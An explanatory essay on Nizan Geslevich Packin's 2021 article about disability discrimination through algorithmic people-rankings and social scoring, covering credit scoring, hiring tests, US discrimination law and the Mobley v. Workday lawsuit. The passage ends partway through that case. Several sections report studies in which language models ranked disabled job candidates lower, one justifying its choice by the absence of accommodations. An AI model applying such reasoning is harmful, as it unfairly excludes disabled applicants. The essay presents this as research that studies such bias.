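# Nizan Geslevich Packin on disability discrimination by AI systems and social scoring

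## The article, its argument and what it means by social scoring

*Disability Discrimination Using Artificial Intelligence Systems and Social Scoring: Can We Disable Digital Bias?* (2021) is a law article by Nizan Geslevich Packin. Packin argues that algorithms that rate people from their personal data rank disabled people below able-bodied people because the algorithms treat everyone alike. These ratings draw on material such as social network posts and are used in decisions about insurance premiums, hiring and social security benefits. She wants legislation under which disabled and able-bodied people who are similarly situated, meaning alike in the respects that matter to a decision, would receive the same ranking. This account is based on the abstracts of the published article and an earlier draft.

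Packin locates the harm in identical treatment. Complaints of discrimination are usually about different treatment, such as when an employer rejects someone because of a trait that should not have counted.

### Packin and the symposium

Packin teaches law at Baruch College, part of the City University of New York, where she is a professor in the Zicklin School of Business. Baruch College lists her main research interests as technology policy, consumer protection and financial regulation. She also holds a post at the University of Haifa's law faculty and, according to that university's profile of her, is deputy director of its Center for Cyber Law and Policy. Before her academic career she practised corporate law for six years at the New York office of Skadden Arps. In a 2024 interview with the American Society of the University of Haifa, she said that her research began with financial regulation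 and moved towards technology and consumer protection as new technologies came to shape more of people's lives.

Packin came to disability from finance and brought the idea of a ranking with her. Most of her publications concern banks, financial start-ups, consumer data and, more recently, crypto-assets. The 2021 article is the only one on Baruch's list with disability in its title.

On 23 October 2020 the *Journal of International and Comparative Law* held an online symposium on AI and a just society, hosted by law professors Carla Reyes of Southern Methodist University and Kristin Johnson of Tulane, according to SMU Dedman School of Law's *The Implications of Artificial Intelligence For a Just Society* (2020). Packin's article grew out of her invited talk there, "Disability Discrimination Using Big Data Systems". The journal published the article in a special issue in December 2021 (pages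 487–512). In her introduction to the issue, Reyes urges those who adopt AI to consider carefully its effects on vulnerable and marginalised groups.

The title of the talk included "Big Data Systems", and the draft appeared on the Social Science Research Network, an online repository for papers, as *Disability Discrimination Using AI Systems, Social Media and Digital Platforms*. "Social scoring" first appeared in the title of the published version. The abstracts differ in the same way. The draft's abstract concerns the "algorithmic assessment of personal characteristics" in general and doesn't mention ranking, which is the whole subject of the published abstract.

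### From credit scores to people-rankings

"People-rankings" is Packin's term for ratings of individuals by their social, reputational, physical, mental and behavioural features. An algorithm analyses a very large body of data, including users' social network uploads, learns which characteristics tend to occur together, and rates each person accordingly. Social scoring is the wider practice in which a company or government ranks people by their conduct, reputation and social ties to make decisions about them. Concern about such scoring predates 2021. In *The Scored Society* (2014), Danielle Keats Citron and Frank Pasquale described how predictive algorithms sort people into good and bad prospects for loans, jobs, housing and insurance.

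An ordinary credit score is much narrower than a social score. Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz, in *On Social Credit and the Right to Be Unnetworked* (2016), define it as a number, produced by a statistical formula, that expresses a person's financial health and creditworthiness at a given moment. The formula weights facts about the applicant, chiefly her past financial behaviour, and compares the weighted values with those of actual borrowers to estimate the risk of lending to her. Someone who has never borrowed gives the formula little to work with. The 2016 article cites a federal estimate that about 26 million Americans had no credit record and another 19.4 million had records that the scoring models could not use.

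Lenders tried to fill the gap with other kinds of data. One card issuer found that customers who bought felt pads for their furniture were excellent credit risks. A charge for marriage counselling could lead to a lower credit limit or a higher interest rate, because card companies had found a strong connection between marital trouble and credit risk. Some lenders then began to look at the applicant's friends. Packin and her co-author Yafit Lev-Aretz, then a fellow at New York University's Information Law Institute, use the term "social credit" for this practice of judging borrowers by data from social networks.

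The main example is Lenddo, a start-up based in Hong Kong. Applicants gave Lenddo access to their social media profiles, which it used to calculate a score that determined whether they got a loan and on what terms. If a borrower defaulted, Lenddo could also lower the scores of the borrower's friends. LendUp, an American lender, made access to social profiles optional, but applicants who revealed more had a better chance of approval. Neo and Earnest, also American, considered social network data alongside applicants' actual incomes. The German firm Kreditech advertised an algorithm that used 20,000 data points, including social media and online shopping data.

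The starkest case is a patent that Facebook secured in 2015. It describes a lender who averages the credit ratings of the people connected to an applicant on a social network. If the average reaches a set minimum, the lender goes on to consider the application. Otherwise, the lender rejects it. Suppose the minimum is 600 and the applicant has three connections, with ratings of 580, 640 and 550. Their average is 590, so the lender rejects her without checking whether she pays her own bills.

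A patent does not prove that a product is in use, and the 2016 article also reports that some lenders held back from using social data. LendUp said that its experiments with such data had succeeded but that it kept the data out of its lending decisions because the law was unclear. Other lenders doubted that social media data alone could support a credit judgement, and a University of Pennsylvania team that studied network-based scores found an ambiguous effect on their accuracy. But Hiller and Jones (2022), in *Who's Keeping Score*, still list social media activity among the data used for alternative credit ratings, along with college grades and the time of day at which a person applies.

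Lenddo's later history matters more for the 2021 article. By early 2015 it had stopped lending and was selling its scoring instead, seeking customers that included telecommunications companies, dating sites and hiring managers. It was now offering employers a method built to predict whether someone would repay a loan. It is also hard to stay out of such a system. Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz argue that people who leave social networks to hide a poor record may look even worse than they are, because people with good records will share them and lenders will draw conclusions from missing information.

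Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz (2020) discuss this wider use, which they call "people-scoring", in *Algorithmic Analysis of Social Behavior for Profiling, Ranking, and Assessment*. The chapter, written for *The Cambridge Handbook of the Law of Algorithms*, came out online four days before the symposium. They write that a traditional credit score measures financial trustworthiness, whereas social scoring is meant to rank individuals comprehensively by their social, reputational and behavioural attributes. They add that the United States and other Western democracies are closer to such a system than their citizens tend to think.

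Unlike that definition, the one in the 2021 abstract lists the words "physical" and "mental". They expressly include people's bodies and minds, and therefore disability, in what the algorithm rates.

The Chinese government's programme differs from the lenders' practice, although its usual English name, the Social Credit System, makes the two easy to confuse. GLOBALCIT, a research project on citizenship, contrasts the programme's reach with that of American credit scoring. A low credit score in the United States may prevent someone from getting a loan, but it does not determine which school her child can attend or whether she can take a high-speed train. China's programme, on this view, targets people as citizens and affects every part of their public life.

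That early picture makes the scheme sound more finished than it was. MERICS, a German research institute on China, found in *China's Social Credit System in 2021* that the scheme was the least digitised of the country's technology-driven surveillance projects and relied heavily on human investigations, reports and decisions. According to the Independent Media Institute's *Alongside China's, Which Social Credit Systems Are Developing* (2025), it was still incomplete four years later, though new national guidelines in March 2025 called for its full integration into economic and social life. The same piece describes American companies' personal scoring as less centralised than China's and in some ways more sophisticated.

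The ranking of people that Packin calls social scoring doesn't require a central register or an official list of good and bad conduct. A government agency can rank people, for instance when deciding on benefits, without running anything like China's social credit system, and so can an insurer or an employer.

### The social model of disability

The draft's abstract uses the social model of disability to explain how a ranking could contribute to disabling a person. On this model, disability comes partly from surroundings, norms and technology, and not from an impairment alone. An impairment is a fact about a body or a mind, such as legs that do not bear weight. How far it disables someone also depends on other people's expectations and habits, and on the tools available.

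Packin gives the example of a wheelchair, which makes up for part of an impairment by letting its user get about. It can't take her up a flight of steps, so whether she can enter a building depends on whether there is a ramp. That depends largely on whether the law requires one. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA), the main US law against disability discrimination, does so for many buildings. The wheelchair serves its purpose only where legal rules produce surroundings in which people with and without wheelchairs can move in a similar way.

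The draft's abstract then carries the point over to software. Digital technologies can make some traits less disabling, as the wheelchair does, but only if the way people use them is free of bias against disabled people. Here a legal ban on discrimination has the part that the ramp had in the example. (A people-ranking that stands between an applicant and a job looks more like the steps than like the wheelchair. Packin's abstract does not make that comparison, but it fits her example.)

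In the draft, Packin also fears that disabled people will be left out of new technology altogether and miss what it offers others. This is because disabilities come in many types and can be hard to detect. Bias against disabled people can also be hard to detect, and it is hard to prove and design around. The published abstract leaves out both this point and the social model, and covers the rankings and what the law should do about them.

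### The argument in six premises

The published abstract is a single paragraph, but it contains a complete argument:

1. Organisations regularly use algorithmic rankings of people, in fields that range from insurance premiums to hiring to social security benefits.
2. The algorithms apply the same criteria to people with disabilities and people without.
3. For that reason, they rank disabled people lower, or as less desirable, than able-bodied people.
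4. When public and private organisations rely on these rankings, the result is discrimination against disabled people, whether purposeful or inadvertent.
5. Disabled people need legislation to protect them against it.
6. The legislation should require that similarly situated disabled and able-bodied people receive the same algorithmic ranking.

The examples in premise 1 are deliberately wide-ranging, though they don't include lending, the subject of much of Packin's earlier work. She gives this range as a reason for legislating, arguing that because so many industries use such algorithms, a single requirement could greatly improve disabled people's opportunities and quality of life.

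Premise 3 claims that disabled people rank lower, and that they do so because the criteria are the same for everyone. Someone could check the first claim by comparing rankings. The second is about the cause, and would be false if, for example, the low rankings came from programmers who had set the software to mark disabled people down.

In premise 4, the organisations that rely on the rankings are the ones that discriminate, whether or not anyone in them intends harm. The premise covers an employer who buys a ranking from a supplier and has never thought about disability. Packin made a related remark about AI in general in her 2024 interview, saying that the people who create these technologies are biased "whether they intend to be or not".

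One could accept premise 5, that disabled people need new legal protection, but reject premise 6 and prefer another form of protection, such as a duty to explain a low ranking or to let a person appeal against it. Packin's rule applies to the ranking itself, whereas the "right to be unnetworked" that she and Lev-Aretz proposed for borrowers in 2016 would have kept most social information out of the lender's calculation.

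## How the same criteria can rank disabled people lower

An employer could rank job applicants with a formula like this invented one:

score = 40 + 0.1 × online contacts + 2 × years of unbroken work

Applicant A has 300 online contacts and has worked for 10 years without a break, so her score is 40 + 30 + 20 = 90. Applicant B could do the job equally well, but a chronic illness has kept her at home for long stretches, so she has only 100 contacts and 4 years of unbroken work. Her score is 40 + 10 + 8 = 58. An employer who interviews only applicants scoring above 70 will not interview B.

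The same formula applies to both women, and disability isn't one of its inputs. If the employer deleted every mention of disability from the files to avoid bias, the scores would still be 90 and 58. Premises 2 and 3 of Packin's argument describe this situation. The example is invented, so it shows only that this can happen. How often it happens depends on what real systems measure.

### Four ways to a low score

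B loses her points through proxies. A proxy is a recorded fact, such as a gap in employment, that statistically stands in for an unrecorded one, such as an illness. This can happen without anyone having illness in mind. The designer of the formula looks for facts that correlated with success among past workers, finds that unbroken work is one of them, and gives it a weight. People who have been seriously ill tend to have fewer unbroken years of work, so they lose points. B loses 12 points this way and another 20 because she has fewer contacts.

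A proxy can be present and still have little effect. *Beyond the Name* (2026), a study of ethnicity, found that language models could still infer candidates' backgrounds from the prose of their résumés after the identifying fields were removed. Any common effect on the candidates' suitability scores was below 0.13 points out of 100, although the study cautions that such measures are too coarse to detect faint effects. The effect in the invented formula is certain only because its weights are visible.

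A system can also learn the wrong idea of what is normal. Suppose an employer trains software on video interviews with its best current staff, few of whom are disabled. The software identifies what they have in common, perhaps steady eye contact and quick answers, and scores applicants by how closely they match. An autistic applicant who looks away while she thinks will score poorly on these traits, which may have little to do with what the job requires. A human designer can also build in such a norm directly. In an example from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2022), a chatbot asks applicants for a cashier job whether they can stand for three hours and ends the interview if they say no. Omar, who uses a wheelchair, answers truthfully and is rejected, though he could do the job sitting down.

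Software has few examples of rare conditions to learn from. Designers usually adjust it to make its average error small. If 10 people in a training set of 10,000 have a certain condition, software that gets all ten wrong loses only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, so the designer has little reason to notice. Grouping disabled people together doesn't help much, because blindness, autism and epilepsy show up quite differently in the data. But a shortage of data makes scores unreliable, not necessarily low, and some of the ten might score too high. The shortage supports premise 3 only if the software, or the organisation using it, treats an unusual pattern as a bad sign.

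Finally, the input may be wrong. In another of the EEOC's examples, a program tests "problem-solving ability" through speech patterns. Sasha, who stutters, meets the requirements for a promotion but scores poorly and doesn't get it, because the program treats fluency as a measure of reasoning. Software that infers attention from gaze direction could similarly misjudge a blind applicant, and a typing test could misjudge someone who types with one hand. The EEOC's cases are illustrations, but *Screened Out* (Luria, Scherer and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which speech recognition and analysis systems performed worse for speakers with various disabilities.

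### When the score is right

Sellers of such scores can reply that the scores are predictive. People with long unbroken careers may, on average, stay longer in a new job. The formula could then be right about most applicants but wrong about B, whose gaps have a different cause. If her illness is likely to interrupt her work again, however, her low score could be accurate, and an objection to it would then have to rest on what the employer owes her.

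That reply depends on evidence that a given score predicts performance, and the evidence is often weaker than the marketing suggests. Luria and colleagues cite 2022 research showing that psychologists had for decades substantially overestimated how well cognitive ability tests predict job performance. Castleman (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found a more basic problem with language models. Given résumés constructed to have a known order of merit, many models could not consistently pick the better-qualified candidate.

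A low rank can also be better than no rank. Suppose a lender used the invented formula and accepted anyone with at least 55 points. If B had never borrowed, a conventional credit formula might have given her no score. The invented formula gives her 58, far below A's score, but she still gets the loan. This is the best argument for alternative data, and premise 3 doesn't rebut it, because that premise compares disabled people with able-bodied people, not with their prospects under the older system.

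### The complaint about Aon's personality test

One detailed allegation about proxies concerns Aon, a consulting firm that says it administers more than 30 million assessments a year. In May 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to investigate the firm. The ACLU's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) accuses Aon of deceptively marketing discriminatory tests as free of bias. Its disability claims mainly concern ADEPT-15, a personality test.

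ADEPT-15 presents statements in pairs. The applicant must choose the one she agrees with more and say how strongly she agrees. She can't skip a pair or accept both. An algorithm uses her earlier answers to select the next pair from more than 1,000 statements. The employer can receive scores on up to 15 traits, such as "Liveliness", "Awareness" and "Positivity".

The ACLU compared some of these statements with questionnaires that clinicians use to screen adults for autism. ADEPT-15 includes "I do better when things are consistent and predictable", while one of the questionnaires includes "I prefer to do things the same way over and over again". Other statements match about as closely, though the ACLU had few to compare and took some of them from its client's memory. It also argues that "Positivity" and "Composure" overlap with the characteristics of depression and anxiety.

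The resemblance is a good reason to expect autistic applicants to answer differently, but it doesn't show how much lower they score or how many lose jobs as a result. The complaint has no scores from autistic applicants. On race, it can cite Aon's own research, in which Black test-takers scored lower on average than white test-takers on gridChallenge, a cognitive test in the form of a game. There is no such figure for disability. According to the ACLU's *Model Cards for gridChallenge ADEPT 15 and vidAssess* (2024), it is unknown whether Aon or its customers have analysed gridChallenge for effects on disabled people.

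Aon's side appears mainly in the marketing that the complaint quotes. The firm says it designed ADEPT-15 "from the ground up" to have minimal differences between groups, including by disability status. It also describes a case in which candidates who reported disabilities passed at a similar rate to those who didn't. This would be the only direct comparison in the dispute, and it favours Aon, but it is quoted without numbers and leaves out anyone who kept a disability private. Aon also says its video interview tool doesn't score visual cues, because the technology can't yet do so without introducing bias. That is a sensible precaution against misread inputs, but it doesn't address the ACLU's complaint about the personality traits.

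No direct reply from Aon to the complaint has come to light, nor any decision by the Commission. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *AI Screening Systems Face Fresh Scrutiny*, an undated note written no later than May 2025, lists the matter as pending. In a related dispute, Dustin Jones, who has diagnoses of autism, post-traumatic stress disorder and depression, sued Aon and MarketStar, a sales company that had rejected him, on 3 December 2025. The EEOC had dismissed his earlier charge and notified him of his right to sue. The *2025 Complaint against AON and MarketStar* (2025) alleges that Aon has never studied whether its tests disadvantage people with conditions like his. Jones took two of the tests in February 2023. He also had interviews, which he says went well, so even on his own account it is hard to tell how much the scores affected the rejection.

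### Disabled people taking the tests

Luria and colleagues at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, watched 17 disabled people attempt up to eight simulated hiring assessments each and then interviewed them. Eleven were hourly workers and the others were lawyers or law students. The assessments included personality tests, games and a video interview with automatic analysis of facial expressions.

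Only one of the seven participants with vision disabilities could complete an attention test that asked whether moving pictures pointed left or right. Two completed an arithmetic game, and they scored in the 1st and 3rd percentiles. These scores are almost useless as a measure of arithmetic, since the players had to find and click equations that moved around the screen. Results were more mixed on a test of workplace judgement with 18 written scenarios. Of the seven participants with cognitive disabilities, one could not finish and four scored in the bottom quarter, where one or two of seven people would typically score. The other two scored in the 67th and 72nd percentiles.

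The study can't establish a rate of exclusion because it had no non-disabled participants and used test-preparation websites whose versions may differ from those that employers buy. Participants also suspected that employers used the tests to keep disabled people out on purpose, which the study could not check. But the barrier for blind participants is clear enough without a comparison group, since most participants who were blind or had low vision reported that their screen readers, which read a display aloud, could not interpret the tests.

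In *Working with the Machine*, written for the American Foundation for the Blind, Shock and Silverman (2026) compare disabled and non-disabled people using survey answers from 362 recent job candidates, 251 of them disabled. Both groups had encountered automated tests or interviews at about the same rate. Among those who described a test, 10% of disabled candidates and 5% of the others ran out of time, and 15% and 5% respectively reported some other problem with it. The last two percentages represent 21 people and 3 people, so the exact ratio means little. The individual accounts are more informative. One blind candidate, sternly warned not to have any other application open during a test of spoken English, closed the screen reader and hired a friend to click the buttons.

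In *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability*, Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2025) searched mainly computing conferences and journals from 2019 to 2023, kept 76 of 423 publications, and recorded 175 instances of harm to disabled people. They sorted these into 48 patterns. Poor quality of service was especially common. The instances included participants' testimony and researchers' comments, and some concerned theoretical scenarios. The findings therefore show the variety of harms that researchers have described, but can't show how often each one occurs.

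### Language models that know about the disability

In the largest experiments, researchers give a language model two or more applications, state which candidate is disabled, and record the model's choice.

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations. They generated résumés from US labour statistics and made eight versions of each, identical except for a block of text giving the candidate's gender, race and disability status. Each model then chose between candidates in 70,800 pairs. Because the paired candidates also differed in their qualifications, the researchers could estimate the effect of the disability label separately. Models that developers had further trained to follow instructions and match human preferences picked disabled candidates 6% less often than equally qualified others,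 though some models favoured the disabled candidate.

That later stage of training made the penalty about two and a half times as large. In the one model family with fully open training data, the safety material contained 34% less about the equal standing of disabled people than about gender, and 40% less than about race. This may explain the penalty, though data from one family is weak evidence about the others. The researchers also found that the later training introduced a further penalty for disabled candidates with no work experience on their résumés, which puts people whose illness has kept them out of work at a disadvantage.

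Human employers do much worse. In the field experiments that Wang, Shen and Thaler use as a benchmark, disabled applicants received 41% fewer positive responses than equally qualified applicants without disabilities. An employer's reply and a model's choice between two résumés aren't quite the same measure, but the difference is large. Replacing a typical recruiter with one of these models might well reduce discrimination against disabled applicants who disclose their disability.

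Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, found a more consistent preference in five smaller or older models. Each model chose among three candidates who were identical except that one disclosed a disability, one reported having none, and one declined to answer. Over about 102,000 trials, every model chose the candidate without a disability most often. One model's stated reason was that such a candidate had "built a career without needing accommodations". Because the candidates differed in nothing else, even a slight bias could decide nearly every choice, so the result is better evidence of the bias's direction than of its size in real hiring.

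For *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) had six models write 2,820 conversations between hiring managers. They found at least one stereotype or similar harm in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates. Their threshold was low, since they counted remarks such as the claim that, with the right tools, these candidates "can be just as productive as anyone else". The study examined the wording of the conversations, so it doesn't show who would have got the job.

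These experiments support premise 3's claim that disabled people rank lower, at least on average and for the models tested. They don't support its claim about identical treatment, because the candidates are alike and the model treats them differently when the label is present. Deleting the label would help these candidates but not applicant B. The inaccessible tests provide direct but small-scale evidence for Packin's own explanation. The Aon complaint would also support it, but is still an allegation.

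### How common is scoring from social-network data?

Premise 1 holds for automated assessment in hiring. In Shock and Silverman's survey, 42% of job candidates had faced an automated test or interview in the previous two years. Luria and colleagues quote a 2023 estimate by the chair of the EEOC that 83% of employers used some form of automated tool in hiring, which could include much more than rankings.

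None of these figures covers employers who score people from their social networks. Aon's tests, the simulated assessments and the résumé experiments all use information that applicants provide as part of applying. Lenddo's approach to hiring managers in 2015 shows that at least one company was selling scores based on social networks, but not how many employers bought them. Figures for insurance and disability benefits are even harder to find. Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri mention research on algorithms that assess disabled people's eligibility for benefits, which gives some support to premise 1 but doesn't establish that the agencies look at anyone's posts. It is therefore fair to say that automated systems "regularly" rank people in hiring, but it is unproven that people are regularly ranked using social-network data.

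The same review reports that text classifiers are more likely to label a statement as toxic if it mentions disability, particularly mental illness. If an organisation did score people's posts with such a classifier, it could rank someone lower for writing about her own depression.

But premise 3 doesn't depend on social-network data. If the employer in the invented example stops counting online contacts, A's score falls to 60 and B's to 48. The gap shrinks from 32 points to 12, but B is still behind because of the years when she was ill.

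## What discrimination law already covers and where it falls short

Under premise 4, relying on a low ranking is discrimination even when nobody meant any harm. US law partly supports this. A disabled job applicant can bring four main kinds of claim, and only one depends on the employer's motive. The table applies these claims to applicant B, who was not offered an interview because illness had left gaps in her career.

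| Claim | Must she prove intent? | What B would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment | Yes | The employer marked her down because of her illness |
| Disparate impact | No | The formula puts disabled applicants as a group at a disadvantage |
| Screen-out | No | The formula excluded her, or tends to exclude people like her, because of a disability |
| Failure to accommodate | No, but the employer must know of her limitation | The employer refused a reasonable change, such as ignoring the gaps |

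B would probably lose a claim of disparate treatment, because the employer scored her with the same formula as everyone else. Packin regards identical treatment as the cause of the harm, but it was the company's defence in *Raytheon v. Hernandez* (2003). Joel Hernandez had resigned after failing a drug test and later, in recovery from addiction, applied to come back. The company turned him down, saying it never rehired people who had left for misconduct. The Supreme Court held that a neutral rule like this was a legitimate reason in a disparate-treatment case. To challenge the rule's effect on recovering addicts, Hernandez needed a disparate-impact claim, which he had raised too late.

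### The ADA's rules for hiring

The other three claims rest on the ADA's list of prohibited practices, which includes using tests and selection criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out" a disabled individual or a class of disabled people. One excluded person is enough, so B wouldn't need statistics about anyone else. The employer can defend the criterion by showing that it is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity, and that no reasonable accommodation would solve the problem.

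That defence makes premise 4 too broad as a statement of law. An employer may rank someone low on a criterion that the job requires, and the ADA protects only applicants who can do the job's essential tasks, with or without accommodation. But even if a system accurately predicts that B's illness is likely to interrupt her work again, the employer would still have to show that the job needs unbroken attendance and that an accommodation such as a flexible schedule wouldn't help.

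When a disability impairs an applicant's senses, hands or speech, a separate rule requires the employer to choose and run tests so that the results reflect the skill being tested and not the impairment. This fits the EEOC's example of Sasha, who stutters, almost exactly. It wouldn't help an autistic applicant whose answers on a personality test count against him, because the rule doesn't list social or cognitive impairments. He would have to rely on the screen-out rule.

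Employers must also make reasonable accommodations for an applicant's known limitations, unless they can show undue hardship. Before making a job offer, they may ask whether the applicant can do particular tasks, but they may not conduct a medical examination or ask whether she has a disability or how severe it is. After an offer, they may require a medical examination if all new employees take one.

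An employer that buys the ranking from a supplier still has these duties. It also discriminates if a contract it takes part in subjects its disabled applicants to prohibited discrimination. It is harder to say whether the supplier is also liable, which is a central question in the case against Workday discussed below.

### When software infers a disability

The ban on medical questions works when an employer can learn about someone's health only by asking. But software might estimate the likelihood that someone has depression from when they post online, or a chronic illness from what they buy.

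*Algorithmic Disability Discrimination* (2020), a chapter in a book on disability and health law, describes existing protection as a patchwork that AI is making ineffective. A health privacy law protects patient data as it passes between healthcare providers, and if the data leaks, the ADA and the Fair Housing Act can limit the damage. As far as privacy is concerned, the chapter's claim fits well when AI infers a health condition from someone's posts or purchases, because no medical record has leaked from a clinic.

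For hiring, though, the claim goes too far. An employer who rejects an applicant because she is predicted to have depression commits disparate treatment, wherever the prediction came from. This can be true even if she is well, because the ADA also protects people whom an employer regards as having an impairment. Applicant B's formula only deducts for gaps and contains no prediction about health, so nobody has regarded her as ill. She can still use the screen-out rule, because it depends on the criterion's effect, regardless of what anyone knew.

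The limit on medical questions is less certain to help. Software can analyse old posts without asking the applicant anything, and it is doubtful that a court would call this an inquiry. Applicants have a better argument about tests. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court held that a well-known psychiatric questionnaire was a medical examination, even though the company said it had used the questionnaire only to measure personality. The same reasoning might apply to a commercial test whose statements resemble those in clinical questionnaires, which the ACLU alleges is true of Aon's test.

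Inference does the most damage to accommodation. The employer must accommodate only *known* limitations, so B would normally have to tell the employer about her illness and ask it to disregard the gaps. She has no reason to do that unless she knows that a formula takes them into account.

### Insurance, benefits and credit

Packin's abstract also names insurance premiums and social security benefits, and here the ADA gives much less.

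The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) contains an exception for insurance. Most of the Act does not restrict insurers from underwriting or classifying risks in ways based on or consistent with state law, unless they use the exception as a "subterfuge" to evade the Act's purposes. The Department of Justice explained the exception in a letter about a woman who said an insurer had refused her health cover because she had Graves' disease and bipolar disorder. The letter said that the ADA may allow insurers to charge more. Since 2014, the Affordable Care Act has stopped most health insurers from refusing people or raising their premiums because of ill health, but it doesn't apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance.

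The scope of the exception is disputed. *Safe but Not Sound*, a law journal article, finds that courts have read it so broadly that health and disability insurers are nearly exempt from the ADA's rules on employment and public accommodations. Frey (2012) describes the case law as unclear and inconsistent, and proposes that Congress exempt insurers only if they have independently calculated actuarial proof that a condition raises costs. That amendment would matter for people-rankings because an insurer that priced policies from social media posts would have to produce this proof to be exempt.

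In 2021, the year of Packin's article, Colorado prohibited insurers from using outside consumer data, or algorithms based on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate on the basis of disability, among other grounds. The law lists social media habits as one example of such data.

Social security benefits fall mainly under section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which prohibits disability discrimination in programmes that receive federal money or that federal agencies run. Its wording is narrower than the ADA's, since it refers to exclusion "solely by reason of" disability. In *Alexander v. Choate* (1985), Tennessee had reduced the number of hospital days its Medicaid programme covered from 20 a year to 14. Among Medicaid patients who used hospitals, 27.4% of those with disabilities needed more than 14 days, compared with 7.8% of the others. The Supreme Court assumed that section 504 covers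 some unintended harm but upheld the cut because it found that both groups had meaningful access to the same 14 days.

This case predates algorithmic scoring but shows the problem Packin describes. Everyone faced the same criterion, disabled people fared worse, and there was no violation. An agency that scored all claimants by one formula could cite the case in its defence. A claimant would do better to argue that the formula denied her meaningful access altogether, for example because it misread her speech. Even if she succeeded, she couldn't win damages from a federal agency, as the Court held in *Lane v. Peña* (1996). The ADA doesn't help, because it expressly leaves the eligibility standards of state and federal disability benefit programmes unchanged.

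Lending comes under a separate law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people whose income comes from public assistance and those who have exercised certain consumer rights. The Act does not list disability, so although a lender may not mark someone down because she lives on disability benefits, the Act has no rule against marking her down for the disability itself.

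Other laws cover part of the gap. The Fair Housing Act prohibits disability discrimination in home loans. The ADA's rules for businesses open to the public explicitly cover banks, and they also prohibit eligibility criteria that screen out disabled people unless the criteria are necessary. But courts disagree about whether those rules apply to a business that exists only online, as a lender like Lenddo did. A private plaintiff who wins can get a court order to change the practice, but not damages. Premise 5, that disabled people need new legislation, is strongest for insurance, benefits and credit.

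A lender that turns down an application must give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them, while a rejected job applicant usually has no such right. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires employers to give notice when they reject someone because of a report from a consumer reporting agency, but this covers a rejection based on a score only if the company that produced the score counts as such an agency.

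### Proving that an algorithm did it

To use the screen-out rule, B has to know that a formula scored her and that gaps lowered the score, but she receives only a rejection or no reply. An employer may use one program to read résumés, another to score them and a third to rank the results, and an outsider can't tell which one excluded her. For a disparate-impact claim, she would also need the results of many other applicants and some way to tell which of them were disabled.

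In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, Kim and Eisler (2026) argue that disparate-impact law suits algorithms better than it suits the human decision-makers for whom Congress and the courts designed it. Many other legal scholars have concluded that discrimination law can't cope with algorithms. Kim and Eisler give three reasons for their view. An algorithm is consistent, so differences between groups aren't obscured by the varying moods and habits of many managers. It is replicable, so an investigator can change one input and run it again. It is also "flat", meaning that a single process produces the result and there aren't several motives to separate.

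The second property matters most in court. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), female employees tried to sue the company together over pay and promotion, and the Supreme Court stopped them because thousands of managers had made the decisions, each in their own way. An algorithm gives plaintiffs the single practice those employees lacked. The employer also has to give a more specific defence, explaining why the job requires these inputs with these weights, which is harder if its own engineers can't explain the model. A plaintiff can also propose a fairer alternative, such as deleting an input, and measure the difference.

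Few of these cases have succeeded. Kim and Eisler blame a lack of information, since applicants don't know which algorithm processed their applications and see only their own results. The essay therefore recommends better detection rather than new prohibitions. Testers would submit made-up applications, employers would report outcomes by protected group, and regulators would have a right to inspect aggregate results.

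Their examples concern race and sex, and their argument applies only partly to disability. Testing works well for detecting proxies. An investigator could submit B's application twice, and the invented formula would return 58 with the gaps and 70 without them. Because the screen-out rule protects a single individual, this comparison could provide much of the evidence that a race claim would need from group statistics. Testing with invented résumés works badly for the barriers that blind participants met in the study by Luria and colleagues, because finding those barriers requires disabled testers who use screen readers.

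Outcome reporting is the weakest part. Kim and Eisler model it on a federal form on which employers report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workforce. Employers generally can't ask about disability before an offer, so they would depend on applicants to volunteer the information, and many people prefer to keep a disability private. A single figure for all disabled applicants could also hide discrimination against people with a particular disability. Suppose half of the 900 applicants without disabilities pass a test, and so do half of the 100 disabled applicants. The test would look fair even if 10 of the disabled applicants were blind and all 10 failed.

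Kim and Eisler value consistency because it makes unequal results easy to see. In a claim for accommodation, however, consistency can be the violation, because the employer applied the same formula to B as to everyone else when it should have made an exception for her. Comparing groups would not reveal this. Kim and Eisler's argument therefore supports a narrower version of premise 5 for hiring. The ADA already prohibits most of what Packin describes in hiring, but applicants lack notice that a formula has scored them and access to evidence about it.

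### Mobley v. Workday

The leading test of these questions is a lawsuit filed in February 2023 by Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday, which supplies hiring systems to thousands of employers, and every application failed, some within hours. Judge Rita Lin rejected his claims of intentional discrimination, as the radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. In July 2024 she allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

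The part of the case about inferred disability came later and concerns another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, who has had cancer and asthma. On 6 March 2026 Lin dismissed her ADA claim but allowed her to amend it. The plaintiffs had alleged that personality tests could reveal anxiety or depression, but the employment lawyer Bussing points out in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the complaint didn't explain how the software could have detected cancer or asthma.

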